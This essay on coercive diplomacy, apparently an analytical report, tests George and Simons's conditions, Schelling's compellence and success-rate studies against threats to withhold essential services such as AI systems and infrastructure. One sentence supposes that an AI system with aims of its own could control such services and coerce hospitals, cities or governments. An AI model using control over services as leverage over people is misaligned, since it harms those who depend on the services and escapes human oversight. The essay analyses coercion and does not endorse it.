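# Conditions for successful coercive diplomacy and their fit to threats to withhold essential services

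## What coercive diplomacy is, and what it means to threaten a cutoff

Coercive diplomacy means backing a demand with a threat of punishment, in the hope that the opponent will comply without a fight. The ultimatum was a common tool of European diplomacy in the nineteenth century, long before the political scientist Alexander George made the strategy a subject of systematic research. In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), George and Simons compare seven crises in which the United States tried it, and draw from them a list of conditions that favour success, including stronger motivation than the opponent's and clear terms of settlement. Those crises set one government against another, usually with warships or bombers behind the threat. The same conditions may not apply to a threat to stop a service that other people cannot do without. Judging whether they do requires careful definitions,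 because writers on coercion use the same few terms in different senses.

### Coercion, force and blackmail

George defines coercive diplomacy narrowly, as a threat credible and painful enough that the party receiving it (the target) sees compliance as the better course. The demand must also be defensive, meaning that the party making the threat (the coercer) wants the target to stop or undo something it has already done. In the usual example, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles it was installing in Cuba, sent the navy to blockade the island and massed troops in the southern United States. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, removed the missiles.

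Deterrence concerns acts that have not happened yet. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) gives the example of a homeowner who installs an alarm and puts up a sign advertising it. If no burglar tries the door, the homeowner never has to do anything more.

The opposite kind of threat, which aims to make someone act, had no settled name in English until the economist Thomas Schelling called it "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He chose the word without much enthusiasm after considering "coercion", "intimidation" and "compulsion". He explains the difference with two cars. In deterrence, a driver parks across a road and waits, leaving the decision to collide to whoever comes along. To compel a parked car to move, the oncoming driver has to go so fast that only the person in the parked car can still prevent the crash.

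Blackmail, in George's sense, is the offensive use of threats to make a victim hand over something of value without resisting. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, Schelling quotes Hitler telling the Austrian chancellor Kurt Schuschnigg that one order would make the "ridiculous scarecrows on the frontier" vanish overnight. Hitler wanted Austria itself, which had taken nothing from Germany that it could give back.

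What Schelling calls brute force requires no decision from the victim. He uses unarmed combat to illustrate how it differs from coercion. A blow can disable a man, but to make him walk to jail, a captor needs a hold that hurts until he walks.

Schelling's term "compellence" covers both what George calls coercive diplomacy and what he calls blackmail. George avoided the term partly because of this overlap and partly because it suggests heavy reliance on threats, and he wanted to leave room for persuasion and compromise.

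### What the coercer has to decide

George sorts defensive demands by how much they require of the opponent. The mildest is that the opponent stop short of its goal, as Kennedy demanded of the communist side in Laos in 1961, when it was winning the civil war there. A harder demand is that the opponent undo what it has already done, as when the United Nations told Iraq in 1990 to leave Kuwait, which it had overrun. The most ambitious is for a change in the opponent's government, and George puts the Reagan administration's pressure on Nicaragua's Sandinista regime in this class. He admits that such a demand stretches his concept to its outer limits, because a coercer that wants to choose another country's rulers is doing more than defending itself.

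Knowing the aim does not yet give anyone a strategy. George describes four "empty boxes" that a policy maker has to fill:

- what to demand
- whether to create a sense of urgency, and how
- what punishment to threaten, and how to make it credible and potent
- whether to add an inducement, and which one

The demand, the urgency, the threatened punishment and the inducements depend on one another. A larger demand makes the target more determined to resist, so it calls for a heavier punishment or a better inducement. A demand that goes beyond what the coercer really needs can also reduce the coercer's advantage in motivation. Urgency can come from a stated deadline or from preparations that imply one. A coercer can make threats through actions as well as words, and the actions can be very small. In April 1961 Kennedy ordered the American "civilian advisers" in Laos to put on their uniforms,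 and George thinks such a step can have a disproportionate effect if it is backed by a credible threat of further action. Inducements range from a seemingly trivial concession that spares the target embarrassment to a settlement that mostly favours the target. The coercer can stiffen or soften any of the four elements as the crisis goes on.

*Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy* (Levy 2008), a review of George's work, describes his variants of the strategy. The starkest is the ultimatum, which states a demand, a time limit and a punishment. If the coercer leaves any of these implicit, it is a tacit ultimatum. In the gradual turning of the screw, the coercer announces from the start that pressure will rise step by step, but sets no urgent deadline. In the try-and-see approach, the coercer makes a demand without an explicit threat or time limit, takes perhaps one limited step, and waits for a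 reaction before taking another.

Governments move between these variants, sometimes without intending to. The campaign to get Iraq out of Kuwait began with tightening sanctions, a fair example of turning the screw, and became an ultimatum in November 1990, when the Security Council set a deadline of 15 January 1991. George and Simons treat the American oil embargo on Japan in July 1941 as a tacit ultimatum, although the punishment had already begun.

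### Threatening to withhold a service

A service-denial threat is a threat to stop providing a service the target depends on unless the target meets a demand. The cutoff is the act of stopping the service. The distinction matters because a threat that succeeds leaves the service running, and outsiders may never learn about the threat.

The oil embargo shows that the basic idea is not new, but the list of things a coercer could withhold keeps growing. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* defines "AI coercion" as the use or withholding of AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another nation. The essay argues that AI is becoming embedded in power grids, finance, healthcare, logistics and defence, and that a handful of companies, in some cases a single person, can extend or withdraw access at will. Its example is Elon Musk's power to shape the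 battlefield in Ukraine by switching coverage from Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, on and off. The definition is broader than a service-denial threat because it includes harmful uses of AI, but narrower because it covers only nations as targets, while a service-denial threat can also target a hospital, a city or a company.

Of the older concepts, Schelling's compellence fits such threats best. Deterrence threatens punishment *if* the other side acts, but Schelling observed that compellence often requires starting the punishment first and continuing *until* the other side acts, because starting is often the only way to convince anyone. The coercer must therefore be able to bear the action for as long as the pressure takes to work, and to stop or reverse it once the target complies, since otherwise the target gains nothing by complying. Withholding supplies can meet both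 requirements. A large bomb meets neither, because nobody quite believes the threat until the bomb goes off, and by then the damage is done.

Schelling saw this himself, and several of his examples are cutoffs. He wrote that landlords have learned to turn off the water and electricity, rather than throw tenants out by force, and let the discomfort build until the tenants leave. He made much the same point about blockades. Cutting off supplies does little on the first day and not much more on the second, and the blockading side never reaches a clear point where it must either back down or cause a catastrophe. The decision, and some of the blame, passes to the side that holds out.

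Schelling's best example is a dispute between allies. In June 1945, French troops under Charles de Gaulle were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and had announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended entirely on those supplies, and they withdrew. Schelling calls this "nonhostile" pressure, not quite enough to provoke a fight.

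Sieges and strikes both inflict harm that continues until the standoff ends. Hunger in a besieged town worsens daily and ends when the gates open. An employer loses money from the first hour of a strike until the two sides settle. The strikers also go without wages the whole time, so the outcome can depend heavily on how much hardship the coercer can bear.

The fit is imperfect in one respect, because a coercer need not start the cutoff before making its demand. It can keep the service running and threaten to stop it on Friday, and Schelling thought that the power to hurt generally works best when its holder keeps it in reserve. The success of such a threat depends on whether the target believes the coercer will carry it out. Once the cutoff is under way, the target knows it is happening and has to guess only how long it will last.

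The political scientist Robert Pape made "denial" a technical term in the study of air power, with a different meaning from denying a service. *Hammer and Anvil*, his 2022 restatement of his earlier book on bombing, defines denial as reducing the enemy's chance of getting what it is fighting for, typically by thwarting its military plan for taking or holding territory. The enemy gives in because it can no longer win. Punishment means attacking or threatening civilians or the civilian economy. If the enemy gives in to punishment, it does so because continuing to fight hurts too much.

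Most cutoffs are punishment in Pape's terms. A government that loses electronic payments or hospital software can still carry out the policy the coercer objects to, but it suffers more for doing so. Some cutoffs also work as denial. An army without supplies may be unable to hold a valley, so Truman's message to de Gaulle worked at least partly in this way, as would cutting satellite links that troops use in battle. Schelling noted that nobody was quite clear whether the blockades of the two world wars were meant to make life unendurable for civilians or to weaken the armies. The same action can also affect a population and its leader differently, as in 1940, when the bombing of London hurt Londoners but was mainly a cause of inefficiency for Churchill. According to War on the Rocks, critics have often found Pape's categories too mechanistic, and the difficulty of classifying cutoffs gives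 that criticism some support.

Pape concluded that punishment from the air has rarely if ever worked, so anyone who classes cutoffs as punishment has to explain why they should do better. One possible explanation is that a cutoff need not kill anyone and can end as soon as the target agrees, whereas the damage from bombing remains. These differences are a reason for caution in applying Pape's findings to cutoffs, but they are not evidence that cutoffs succeed.

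### A defensive theory and an offensive coercer

Some cutoffs fit George's definition. Truman, for example, wanted the French to undo an occupation, which is what George means by a defensive demand. But if whoever controls an essential service wants money, office or authority that it has never had, George calls this blackmail, which he excluded from his subject. His conditions come from cases that he and his colleagues selected as defensive, so we can't assume they apply to blackmail.

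George's 1971 list of favourable conditions for coercive diplomacy included "usable military options". George and Simons dropped this condition from the 1994 list because newer cases and a survey of older ultimatums had persuaded them that coercers can sometimes apply pressure by nonmilitary means. They wanted the revised list to be relevant wherever someone might consider coercive diplomacy. A threat to withhold a service therefore fits the concept as far as the means are concerned.

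The change does not address the *purpose*, so the argument on that point has to come from Levy. He doubts that analysts can apply the labels cleanly, since the parties will disagree about who is attacking whom. (A company that withdraws its service after a government has passed a law against it would presumably say that it is defending itself.) He then argues that all of George's conditions can be applied to offensive demands, and that several of them show why such demands are harder to win. People give more weight to a loss than to an equal gain, and they take larger risks to avoid a loss. A target will therefore resist harder when it must surrender something it already had than when it must give up a fresh conquest. International law also favours the defender, so an aggressor has less legitimacy and can expect less support. But urgency, fear of escalation and clear demands might matter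 just as much to an aggressor.

Levy's example is Hitler between the Rhineland crisis of 1936 and the invasion of Poland in 1939. Each German demand was specific and small enough to weaken the will to resist it. Hitler backed each one with a tacit or explicit ultimatum and sometimes added an assurance, such as the promise that this was his last territorial demand in Europe. The example is persuasive evidence that an aggressor can meet George's conditions, but thin evidence of how often that happens, because it covers one leader's run of successes, which ended in a world war.

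So it seems reasonable to apply the conditions to service-denial threats, and to expect them to be harder to meet when the coercer is out for gain. Much remains uncertain, though. In all seven of George and Simons's cases, the coercer was the United States government, which had the strongest or nearly the strongest armed forces in the world. A coercer that controls automated infrastructure might be a state, a company, a small group of people or an AI system with aims of its own, and no case in the book shows how a target would treat a threat with no army behind it. Cases about soldiers and missiles also don't settle how people behave when they could lose something they use every day and may be able to replace.

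### An illustrative calculation

George's general model assumes a target that compares the cost of refusing with the cost of giving in. A simple inequality makes the comparison explicit. The target yields if

p × L > D + F + q × R

The left side is what the target expects to lose by refusing, and the right side is what it expects to lose by yielding. The numbers in the table are illustrative and aren't drawn from any historical case, and the units are arbitrary.

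| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance of a cutoff if the target refuses, as the target sees it | 0.8 |
| L | the target's total loss until substitutes are in place | 100 |
| D | cost of doing what the coercer demands | 40 |
| F | loss of face from giving in | 15 |
| q | chance that the coercer comes back with further demands | 0.5 |
| R | cost of those further demands | 60 |

The chance p expresses the threat's *credibility*, meaning the target's belief that the coercer will carry it out.

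The loss L depends on *substitution time*, the time the target needs to replace the service well enough to bear its absence. Suppose the target loses 10 units a day at first, and the daily loss falls evenly to zero over 20 days as the target finds other arrangements. Plotted against time, the daily loss forms a triangle whose area is the total loss, ½ × 10 × 20 = 100 units.

D is the price of the demand itself. An inducement makes yielding cheaper, so it can be counted as a reduction in D.

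F represents what a target loses by giving in, beyond the concession itself. Schelling remarked that leaving the American naval base at Guantánamo when Fidel Castro turned off its water would have been a conspicuous act of submission, but that the Americans might have left without embarrassment if an earthquake had dried up the supply. Anything that lets a target yield without humiliation or political ruin is *face-saving* and reduces F.

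The product q × R measures the disadvantage of a weak *assurance*. An assurance is the coercer's promise that, if the target complies, the threatened harm will not follow and demands will not grow. Schelling observed that even ordinary blackmailers find assurances "troublesome". They are hard to give because a victim who pays once has shown a willingness to pay.

With these values, the target's expected loss is 0.8 × 100 = 80 if it refuses and 40 + 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 85 if it yields. It therefore refuses, even though the cutoff would do two and a half times as much harm as meeting the demand. The difference is only five units, so a modest change in any one term could reverse the decision. For instance, the target would yield if it put the chance of a cutoff above 0.85 and nothing else changed.

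Just Security asserts that "the mere fact of dependence creates leverage". In this calculation, dependence helps the coercer only by raising L. A target that depends heavily on a service can still refuse because it doubts the threat or expects another demand to follow.

The inequality simplifies a great deal. George thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to measure the variables in his own model well enough to predict outcomes, and he warned that real leaders do not take in or weigh information as the model assumes. Levy's point about losses suggests that a real target might hold out even when, by the inequality, it should give in. Yielding means a certain loss of at least 55, while refusing leaves the target one chance in five of losing nothing, and people who face losses either way tend to gamble.

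The formula leaves out the coercer's own position, which also matters. In bargaining theory, the *disagreement point* is what each side is left with if bargaining fails. If the target refuses and the coercer carries out the cutoff, the target bears its loss, while the coercer gets no concession and may lose revenue, allies or safety. If the target can see that the coercer would lose a lot, it has reason to set p well below 0.8.

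## Where the conditions come from and how often coercion works

George doubted that anyone could calculate what a target will do, so he looked to past crises for circumstances that were present when coercion worked and absent when it failed. His list is still a common starting point for research, although it rests on very few cases. Several scholars have since counted larger numbers of attempts and tend to find that threats alone succeed about one time in three.

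### Seven American crises

The first edition of *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1971), by George, David Hall and William Simons, contained case studies of Laos, Cuba and Vietnam. For the 1994 edition, George, Simons and their contributors revised those studies and added four more.

| Crisis | What the United States demanded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | that Japan withdraw from China | failure: Japan attacked |
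| Laos, 1961–62 | that communist forces halt and accept a ceasefire | success |
| Cuba, 1962 | that the Soviet Union remove its missiles | success |
| Vietnam, 1965 | that North Vietnam stop supporting the war in the South | failure: the war grew |
| Libya, 1986 | that Muammar Qaddafi stop supporting terrorism | ambiguous |
| Nicaragua, 1980s | that the Sandinistas change the country's government | ambiguous |
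| Persian Gulf, 1990–91 | that Iraq leave Kuwait | failure: a coalition drove Iraq out |

According to Levy, all of George's empirical work is based on structured, focused comparison, in which the researcher asks the same questions about every case. For coercive diplomacy, the questions included what risks the threat carried and what part the opponent's allies played. George and Simons wanted to tell policy makers when the strategy is reasonable to try, not to find a law that would explain every outcome.

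The comparison showed that the type of demand does not decide the result. Demands to stop an action succeeded in Laos but failed in Vietnam, and demands to undo one succeeded in Cuba but failed with Japan and Iraq. Only the demand for a change of government looked unpromising in itself, and that finding is based only on Nicaragua.

The results in Libya and Nicaragua are both ambiguous because the effects of American pressure are hard to trace. Nobody could say how much influence Qaddafi had over the various terrorist groups, or how long the American air strikes of 1986 restrained him. In Nicaragua, American pressure was one influence among many, including mediation by other Central American governments.

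### The eight conditions

The concluding chapter of the 1994 book describes eight conditions. Its summary table has nine rows, because it lists domestic and international support separately.

| Condition | Meaning | Examples from the seven crises |
|---|---|---|
| Clear objective | The coercer knows what it wants and demands it consistently | Clear in Laos, Cuba, Pearl Harbor and the Gulf; muddled in Vietnam and Nicaragua |
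| Strong motivation | The coercer cares enough to bear the costs and risks | Strong in Cuba from the start; faded in Libya after the air strikes |
| Asymmetry of motivation | The target believes that the coercer cares more about the dispute | Kennedy achieved this in Laos and Cuba; Johnson did not in Vietnam, nor Bush in the Gulf |
| Sense of urgency | The target believes that it must respond soon | Present in Laos and Cuba; doubtful in the Gulf, despite a deadline |
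| Strong leadership | Leaders control the policy and the people who carry it out | Kennedy did in Cuba; Roosevelt did not over the oil embargo of 1941 |
| Domestic and international support | The coercer has enough backing at home and abroad | Strong in Cuba and the Gulf; weak in Nicaragua |
| Fear of unacceptable escalation | The target expects something worse than compliance if it refuses | Khrushchev feared it; North Vietnam's leaders showed little sign of it |
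| Clear terms of settlement | Both sides know exactly how the crisis will end | Kennedy agreed in advance to some details of a neutral Laos; Reagan gave Nicaragua no suitable assurances |

George and Simons judged four of these particularly significant. Three are the target's beliefs that the coercer cares more than it does, that time is short, and that refusal will bring an escalation it can't accept. The fourth is clarity about the terms of settlement. The Laos and Cuba crises had all four, and none of the other five clearly had more than one.

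The Gulf crisis shows why George and Simons put so much weight on what the target believes. President Bush had a clear objective, strong motivation, firm leadership and unusually wide support at home and abroad, which made up half the conditions on their list, but Iraq still refused to leave Kuwait. George and Simons think Saddam Hussein expected Arab politics and Islamic fervour to break up the coalition against him, and underestimated either its unity or its ability to win on the ground.

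They chose the word "favor" because no single condition is sufficient for success, and they would call very few necessary. Their main finding is that skilful diplomacy can exploit favourable conditions, and sometimes help to create them, but can't make up for their absence.

### Two later lists

Jakobsen (2007), in *Coercive Diplomacy*, offers a much shorter list, which he calls the "ideal policy". It has four parts:

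- a credible threat to defeat the opponent, or deny it its objectives, quickly and at little cost
- a deadline
- credible assurances against future demands
- an offer of carrots

Jakobsen makes a stronger claim for his list than George and Simons made for theirs. He argues that coercion can fail even when a government meets all four conditions, and is certain to fail if the government misses any of them. He limits the claim to highly committed opponents, by which he means military aggressors, states seeking weapons of mass destruction, and terrorists and their sponsors.

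Jakobsen's four requirements are all things the coercer does, which makes them easier to check. An outsider can usually find out whether a government set a deadline, but has much more trouble finding out whether the other side felt any urgency. But a coercer can meet all four requirements and still not convince the target. Jakobsen also points out that the requirements are in tension, since the coercer has to frighten the target and reassure it at the same time.

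Jentleson and Whytock's *Who "Won" Libya?* draws on a single case, American pressure on Libya between 1981 and 2003. In their account, the pressure failed under Reagan, had mixed results in the following decade, and succeeded after secret talks began in 1999. Libya handed over two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing that year, and in December 2003 it agreed to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes.

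They explain the change partly by three features of the coercer's strategy. *Proportionality* is a match between what the coercer demands and the means it uses. Coercers usually lose it by demanding a new regime rather than a new policy, since limited means can rarely make a government give up power. *Reciprocity* means that both sides understand the coercer's rewards to be linked to the target's concessions. The target shouldn't expect the rewards without conceding, or doubt that they will come if it concedes. *Coercive credibility* means that the target believes refusal will have consequences.

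The rest of their explanation concerns the target's internal politics. Elites can act as a "transmission belt", carrying outside pressure to the leader, or as a "circuit breaker" that blocks it. George and Simons's list of conditions includes no equivalent. This matters for cutoffs because the people who suffer most from losing a service may have no influence over the decision to yield.

The lists overlap in five areas.

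| Area | George and Simons | Jakobsen | Jentleson and Whytock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coercer cares more than the target | strong motivation; asymmetry of motivation | no separate requirement | proportionality, in part |
| Clear demands and terms | clear objective; clear terms of settlement | no separate requirement | reciprocity, in part |
| Urgency | sense of urgency | deadline | no separate requirement |
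| Fear of escalation | fear of unacceptable escalation | threat of quick defeat or denial | coercive credibility |
| Terms the target can safely accept | clear terms of settlement, in part | assurances; carrots | reciprocity; the target's internal politics |

Jentleson wrote the chapter on Nicaragua in George and Simons's book, and Jakobsen cites the book among his sources. The overlap is therefore not independent confirmation, but it does show which ideas other specialists found worth keeping. Strong leadership and political support fall outside the five areas because they concern the coercer's ability to sustain its policy, which can vary greatly between a government, a company and a few individuals.

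Face-saving doesn't appear as a separate condition on any of the lists. George treats it as an inducement, often one that is easy to grant, and he and Simons name humiliation among the reasons a target may reject an ultimatum. Jakobsen explains that face-saving is so important because the target has to change its behaviour visibly, for instance by withdrawing an army, and its leaders may lose power if their own side sees this as betrayal. Haun builds a theory on that danger in *Coercion, Survival, and War*, arguing that weak states resist strong ones when conceding would threaten the survival of the state or its regime. Face-saving therefore belongs with assurances, in the last row of the table, because both determine whether yielding is safe.

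### How often coercion works

The success rate that scholars quote most often for coercive diplomacy is 32 percent. It comes from Art (2003), *Coercive diplomacy*, the concluding chapter of a book he edited with Patrick Cronin. The book covers American efforts of the 1990s in Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia, Kosovo, Iraq, North Korea and the Taiwan Strait, as well as the American response to terrorism. Jentleson and Whytock make clear that Art calculated the rate from George's cases and the new ones together, not from the 1990s alone. Richard Norton (2004), who reviewed the book for the *Naval War College Review*, writes that coercive diplomacy fails two times out of three.

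Haun counts thirty crises between 1950 and 2011 in which the United States threatened or used force against a much weaker state. In 23 of them it chose coercion over taking what it wanted by force. The targets resisted about half the time, and about half of those confrontations ended in war. But Haun counts limited uses of force, such as a single air raid, as coercion. Threats alone failed in 13 of 19 cases. He gives two reasons for the difference. A coercer sometimes has to use a little force before the target believes its threats, and it sometimes demands too much at first and later lowers its demands.

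Haun's doctoral thesis, *On Death Ground* (2010), goes back further, covering 116 crises between great powers and weak states from 1918 to 2003. It found that coercion, again including limited force, succeeded in just over half of them.

Jakobsen counts "exchanges", meaning single rounds of demand and response, so one conflict can include several. Western states engaged in 37 between 1990 and 2005. Of these, 21 were attempts to stop or reverse military aggression. Twelve of those attempts failed, five brought temporary compliance, three brought lasting compliance after limited force, and only one brought lasting compliance without force. Adding the exchanges over weapons programmes and terrorism raises the number of lasting successes to five.

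| Count | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Art: George's cases and those in his book with Cronin | compliance short of full-scale force | 32% |
| Haun: US threats against weak states, 1950–2011 | main objectives achieved by threat alone | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| Haun's thesis: great powers against weak states, 1918–2003 | success by threats or limited force | just over half |
| Jakobsen: Western exchanges, 1990–2005 | compliance, even if temporary | 15 of 37 (41%) |
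| Same exchanges | lasting compliance | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| Same exchanges | lasting compliance without force | 2 of 37 (5%) |

The last three rows describe the same events, and which one to use depends on what the coercer wants. Compliance that lasts a week may be enough for a coercer who wants a single payment or a prisoner's release, but one who wants a government to follow a different policy for years needs lasting compliance.

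Scholars also disagree about individual cases. The only bloodless success against aggression that Jakobsen counts is Haiti in 1994, when the military rulers agreed to step down. Jentleson and Whytock do not count it as coercive diplomacy, because it took the deployment of a full-scale American intervention force. Norton notes that the Haitian leader, General Raoul Cédras, gave in only after confirming that the invasion force was on its way. Jakobsen classes the 1999 bombing of Serbia over Kosovo as a costly success, since Serbia could have fought on, while others call it a war and therefore a failure of coercive diplomacy. Scholars even disagree about who coerced whom over North Korea's nuclear programme. William Drennan, who wrote the chapter on that case in Art and Cronin's book, argues that North Korea successfully coerced the United States.

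Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, also says that strong states prevail only a third of the time, and Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find a 30 percent success rate for nuclear threats meant to compel. The agreement on roughly a third is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because several of these studies draw on the same crises, particularly those over Iraq and the former Yugoslavia. The figures are good evidence that threats by powerful states often fail, but they are not precise enough to serve as odds for the next threat.

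*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) has the broadest collection of cases. It contains 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another materially change the existing situation and threatened military force if it refused. Sechser built the collection because researchers had neglected such threats. A search of political science journals from 1960 to 2006 found 152 security articles with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title and four with "compellence" or "compellent".

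Sechser leaves implicit and ambiguous demands out of his dataset, reasoning that a threat may fail simply because the target misunderstood it. That is sensible, but it means his data can't show how much difference a clear demand makes, since every demand in it is fairly clear. Deadlines are easier to study because he doesn't require one, and he observes that most of these threats had no explicit deadline.

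The data exclude threats by or against companies, rebel groups and individuals, as well as threats to withhold something instead of using force. Truman's warning to de Gaulle about supplies would therefore not qualify, nor would a technology company's threat to stop serving a ministry.

### The record of economic sanctions

Sanctions are closer to a cutoff, because the coercer withholds trade, money or supplies. In the best-known survey, which covers cases from 1900 to 1990, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott put the success rate at 34 percent overall and 24 percent for sanctions that began after 1973. Pape re-examined the supposed successes, attributed many of them to military force, and estimated the rate at below 5 percent.

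Combining sanctions with military pressure may not help. The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy*, a study of American force short of war, found that military coercion was significantly less likely to succeed when combined with sanctions. Targets may take sanctions as a sign that the coercer would rather not fight. Or governments may add sanctions in cases that are already going badly, in which case the sanctions don't cause the failure.

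All these figures describe sanctions that governments put in place. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that this distorts the record, because the most effective threats work before sanctions are imposed. Sanctions hurt both sides, and a target that can see the coercer is serious, and that it will have to give in eventually, does better to give in at once. The targets that let sanctions begin are therefore disproportionately the stubborn ones. When Drezner looked at threats as well as sanctions, he found that many disputes ended at the threat stage, with larger concessions than when sanctions were imposed.

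The distortion could be large. Suppose coercers make 100 threats. Sixty targets give in quietly, and the other 40 refuse and suffer sanctions, after which 10 of them yield. A researcher who studies only the sanctions would count 10 successes in 40 cases, or 25 percent, although 70 of the 100 threats worked.

Failed threats can also go unrecorded. If coercers made another 100 threats that the targets ignored and the coercers then quietly dropped, the true rate would be 70 in 200, or 35 percent. Drezner's argument gives good reason to doubt that the record of sanctions measures the power of threats, but it doesn't establish the success rate of unrecorded threats. The problem is probably worse for service-denial threats than for sanctions, which governments usually announce. A supplier can threaten a customer in private, and if the customer gives in, both may prefer to keep quiet about it.

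### Other distortions in the counts

Some threats in the data were never meant to work. Haun writes that in the last days before the January 1991 deadline, the White House feared Saddam Hussein might comply, because withdrawing from Kuwait would have left his best troops intact and his regime in power. Haun also argues that in 2002 George W. Bush had already decided on war with Iraq and made demands at the United Nations to justify it. Art accepts that leaders sometimes try coercive diplomacy only to show their own public that they have tried everything.

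Sechser keeps cases in which the coercer wanted the target to refuse, because such insincerity is often obvious only afterwards and the target had to respond without that knowledge. This choice suits studies of how targets react, but it means that a low success rate partly reflects insincere demands.

The opponents aren't a representative sample either. Jakobsen observes that most governments that fear a military response never invade a neighbour or start a secret weapons programme. Those that go ahead have already accepted the risk, and probably believe that vital interests are at stake. His 37 exchanges therefore show how coercion works on unusually determined opponents. A hospital or a city that depends on a payment system hasn't already chosen to risk a confrontation, so it might be easier to coerce, but these studies don't show that it would be.

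Levy points out another problem with George's cases, which is that the analysis leaves out what led the United States to try coercive diplomacy. If governments make threats only when they care a good deal about the outcome, nearly every case will involve a motivated coercer, whether the threat succeeds or fails. Motivation will then appear to matter less than it does. To correct for this, a researcher would also have to study disputes in which a government considered making a threat but decided against it.

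### How well the list stands up

The most basic weakness of George and Simons's list is that it rests on too few cases for any comparison to separate the effects of the factors involved. Jentleson and Whytock count five contextual variables in the book (such as whether the target has allies), nine conditions and four variants of the strategy, which makes eighteen factors for seven cases.

The two clear successes also have much in common besides the four favoured conditions. In both, Kennedy was president and Khrushchev led the Soviet Union, and they took place within about eighteen months of each other. Both men wanted better relations afterwards, and Kennedy offered substantial concessions in each crisis. Perhaps the concessions were the main reason for both successes. George and Simons acknowledge that they can only show that the conditions were present together in the two successes, and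 that the other cases don't offer enough evidence to rank the conditions. They also can't show whether an ultimatum is needed, since Kennedy used something close to one both times.

A more serious danger is circular reasoning. After a threat fails, anyone can say that it wasn't credible or potent enough. George calls such statements "pseudo-explanations", because the only evidence for them is the failure they are supposed to explain. His remedy is good information about how both sides made their decisions.

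By that standard, some of the book's own judgments are shaky. George and Simons admit they lack data on Saddam Hussein's thinking, yet two of the four most significant conditions in the Gulf case, asymmetry of motivation and fear of escalation, depend on what he believed. They also suggest that when coercive diplomacy fails, the most likely reason is that the situation was "intrinsically wrong for the strategy". This explanation could fit any failure unless someone can identify such situations beforehand.

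The risk of circularity is smaller for conditions that an outsider can check before the target answers. Haun's argument about survival has this merit, because anyone can see in advance whether a coercer is demanding part of a country's homeland or the removal of its government. Jakobsen's four requirements have it too, at least in part, and his exchanges provide a rough test. Of the 21 attempts to counter aggression, only six met all four requirements. The strategies that Jakobsen lists for each exchange give this breakdown:

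| Strategy | Lasting success | Temporary success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four requirements (6 exchanges) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fewer than four (15 exchanges) | 1 | 2 | 12 |

This striking pattern supports the mixture of threat, urgency, assurance and inducement that George recommended, but it doesn't prove that the mixture works. Jakobsen first published his requirements in 1998, after most of these exchanges had ended, and the judgment that a threat was "credible" can still depend on knowing the outcome. Governments may also put together the whole package only when they care a great deal and their allies agree, so that commitment explains both the package and the success.

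The table also contradicts his claim that anything less is guaranteed to fail. Three of the fifteen attempts that did not meet every requirement achieved something, including an American missile attack on Iraq in 1996 that he scores as a lasting success, although it came with no deadline, inducement or assurance. There are more exceptions among disputes over weapons programmes. None of those nine exchanges met all four requirements, because the West could not deny its opponents what they wanted quickly and with little loss, but four produced temporary compliance and one, with Libya, a lasting agreement.

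Libya is the most useful of these exceptions for thinking about cutoffs. Western governments made no explicit threat of force during the final negotiations, which followed years of sanctions. They offered rewards and gave assurances against regime change, and Jakobsen thinks the assurances were crucial. But the invasion of Iraq took place in the same year, and officials still disagree about how much it frightened Qaddafi. The case therefore shows that coercion can succeed without an explicit military threat, but not that it can succeed when the target has no reason to fear an attack.

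The evidence on raw power is much firmer. Jentleson and Whytock point out that the United States was militarily stronger than its target in every case that George and Simons or Art and Cronin studied, and that it failed more often than it succeeded. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann compare the outcomes of more than 200 threats and find that states with nuclear weapons do no better than states without them, even when they have nuclear superiority over their opponents. They argue that when the coercer's own survival isn't at stake, nuclear threats are usually not believable because carrying them out would do the coercer too much harm. A controller of essential services could face the same difficulty if a complete cutoff would ruin its own business or turn everyone against it.

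## Whether the coercer wants it more than the target

States often fail to coerce much weaker targets. George and Simons attribute several of these failures partly to the lack of an *asymmetry of motivation* in the coercer's favour, which exists when the coercer cares more than the target about what is at stake. When the threat is to withhold a service, this condition is easily confused with how badly the target needs the service.

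### What the condition means

George uses "motivation" to mean what a side believes it has at stake in a dispute, how much importance it attaches to those interests, and how much loss and risk it will accept for them. An asymmetry of motivation favours the coercer when the target believes that the coercer cares more than the target does about what is being demanded, such as a withdrawal or the repeal of a law. A coercer that cares intensely therefore gains no advantage from this if the target thinks its motivation is weak.

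North Vietnam's leaders accepted Kennedy's modest terms for Laos in 1961 but rejected Johnson's demands in 1965. The Laos terms left them well placed to pursue their main goal in South Vietnam, whereas Johnson wanted them to give up that goal just when they seemed close to uniting the country. They also doubted Johnson's commitment, and apparently took the American bombing for an attempt to improve Washington's position before negotiations.

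George and Simons describe two ways a coercer can shift the balance of motivation in its favour. It can demand only what it needs to protect its own vital interests, and avoid demands that touch the target's. It can also offer something that makes the target less determined to resist. Kennedy did both over Laos and Cuba. Johnson tried the second in April 1965 with a public offer to North Vietnam, and said privately that its leader, Ho Chi Minh, could not resist it. George and Simons suspect that Hanoi saw the offer as a bribe for abandoning its allies in the South. Inducements seem to work poorly when accepting them means giving up what the target is fighting for.

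In the inequality p × L > D + F + q × R, both methods reduce D, what the target loses by doing what the coercer demands. The coercer's motivation affects p, the perceived chance of a cutoff, because a target that thinks the coercer cares little will expect it to back down.

Dependence is measured by a different term, L, the loss from going without the service. A hospital may be unable to function without its software supplier and still care far more than the supplier does about keeping patients' records private. A supplier that demands those records has the advantage in dependence but not in motivation.

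### Does dependence give power?

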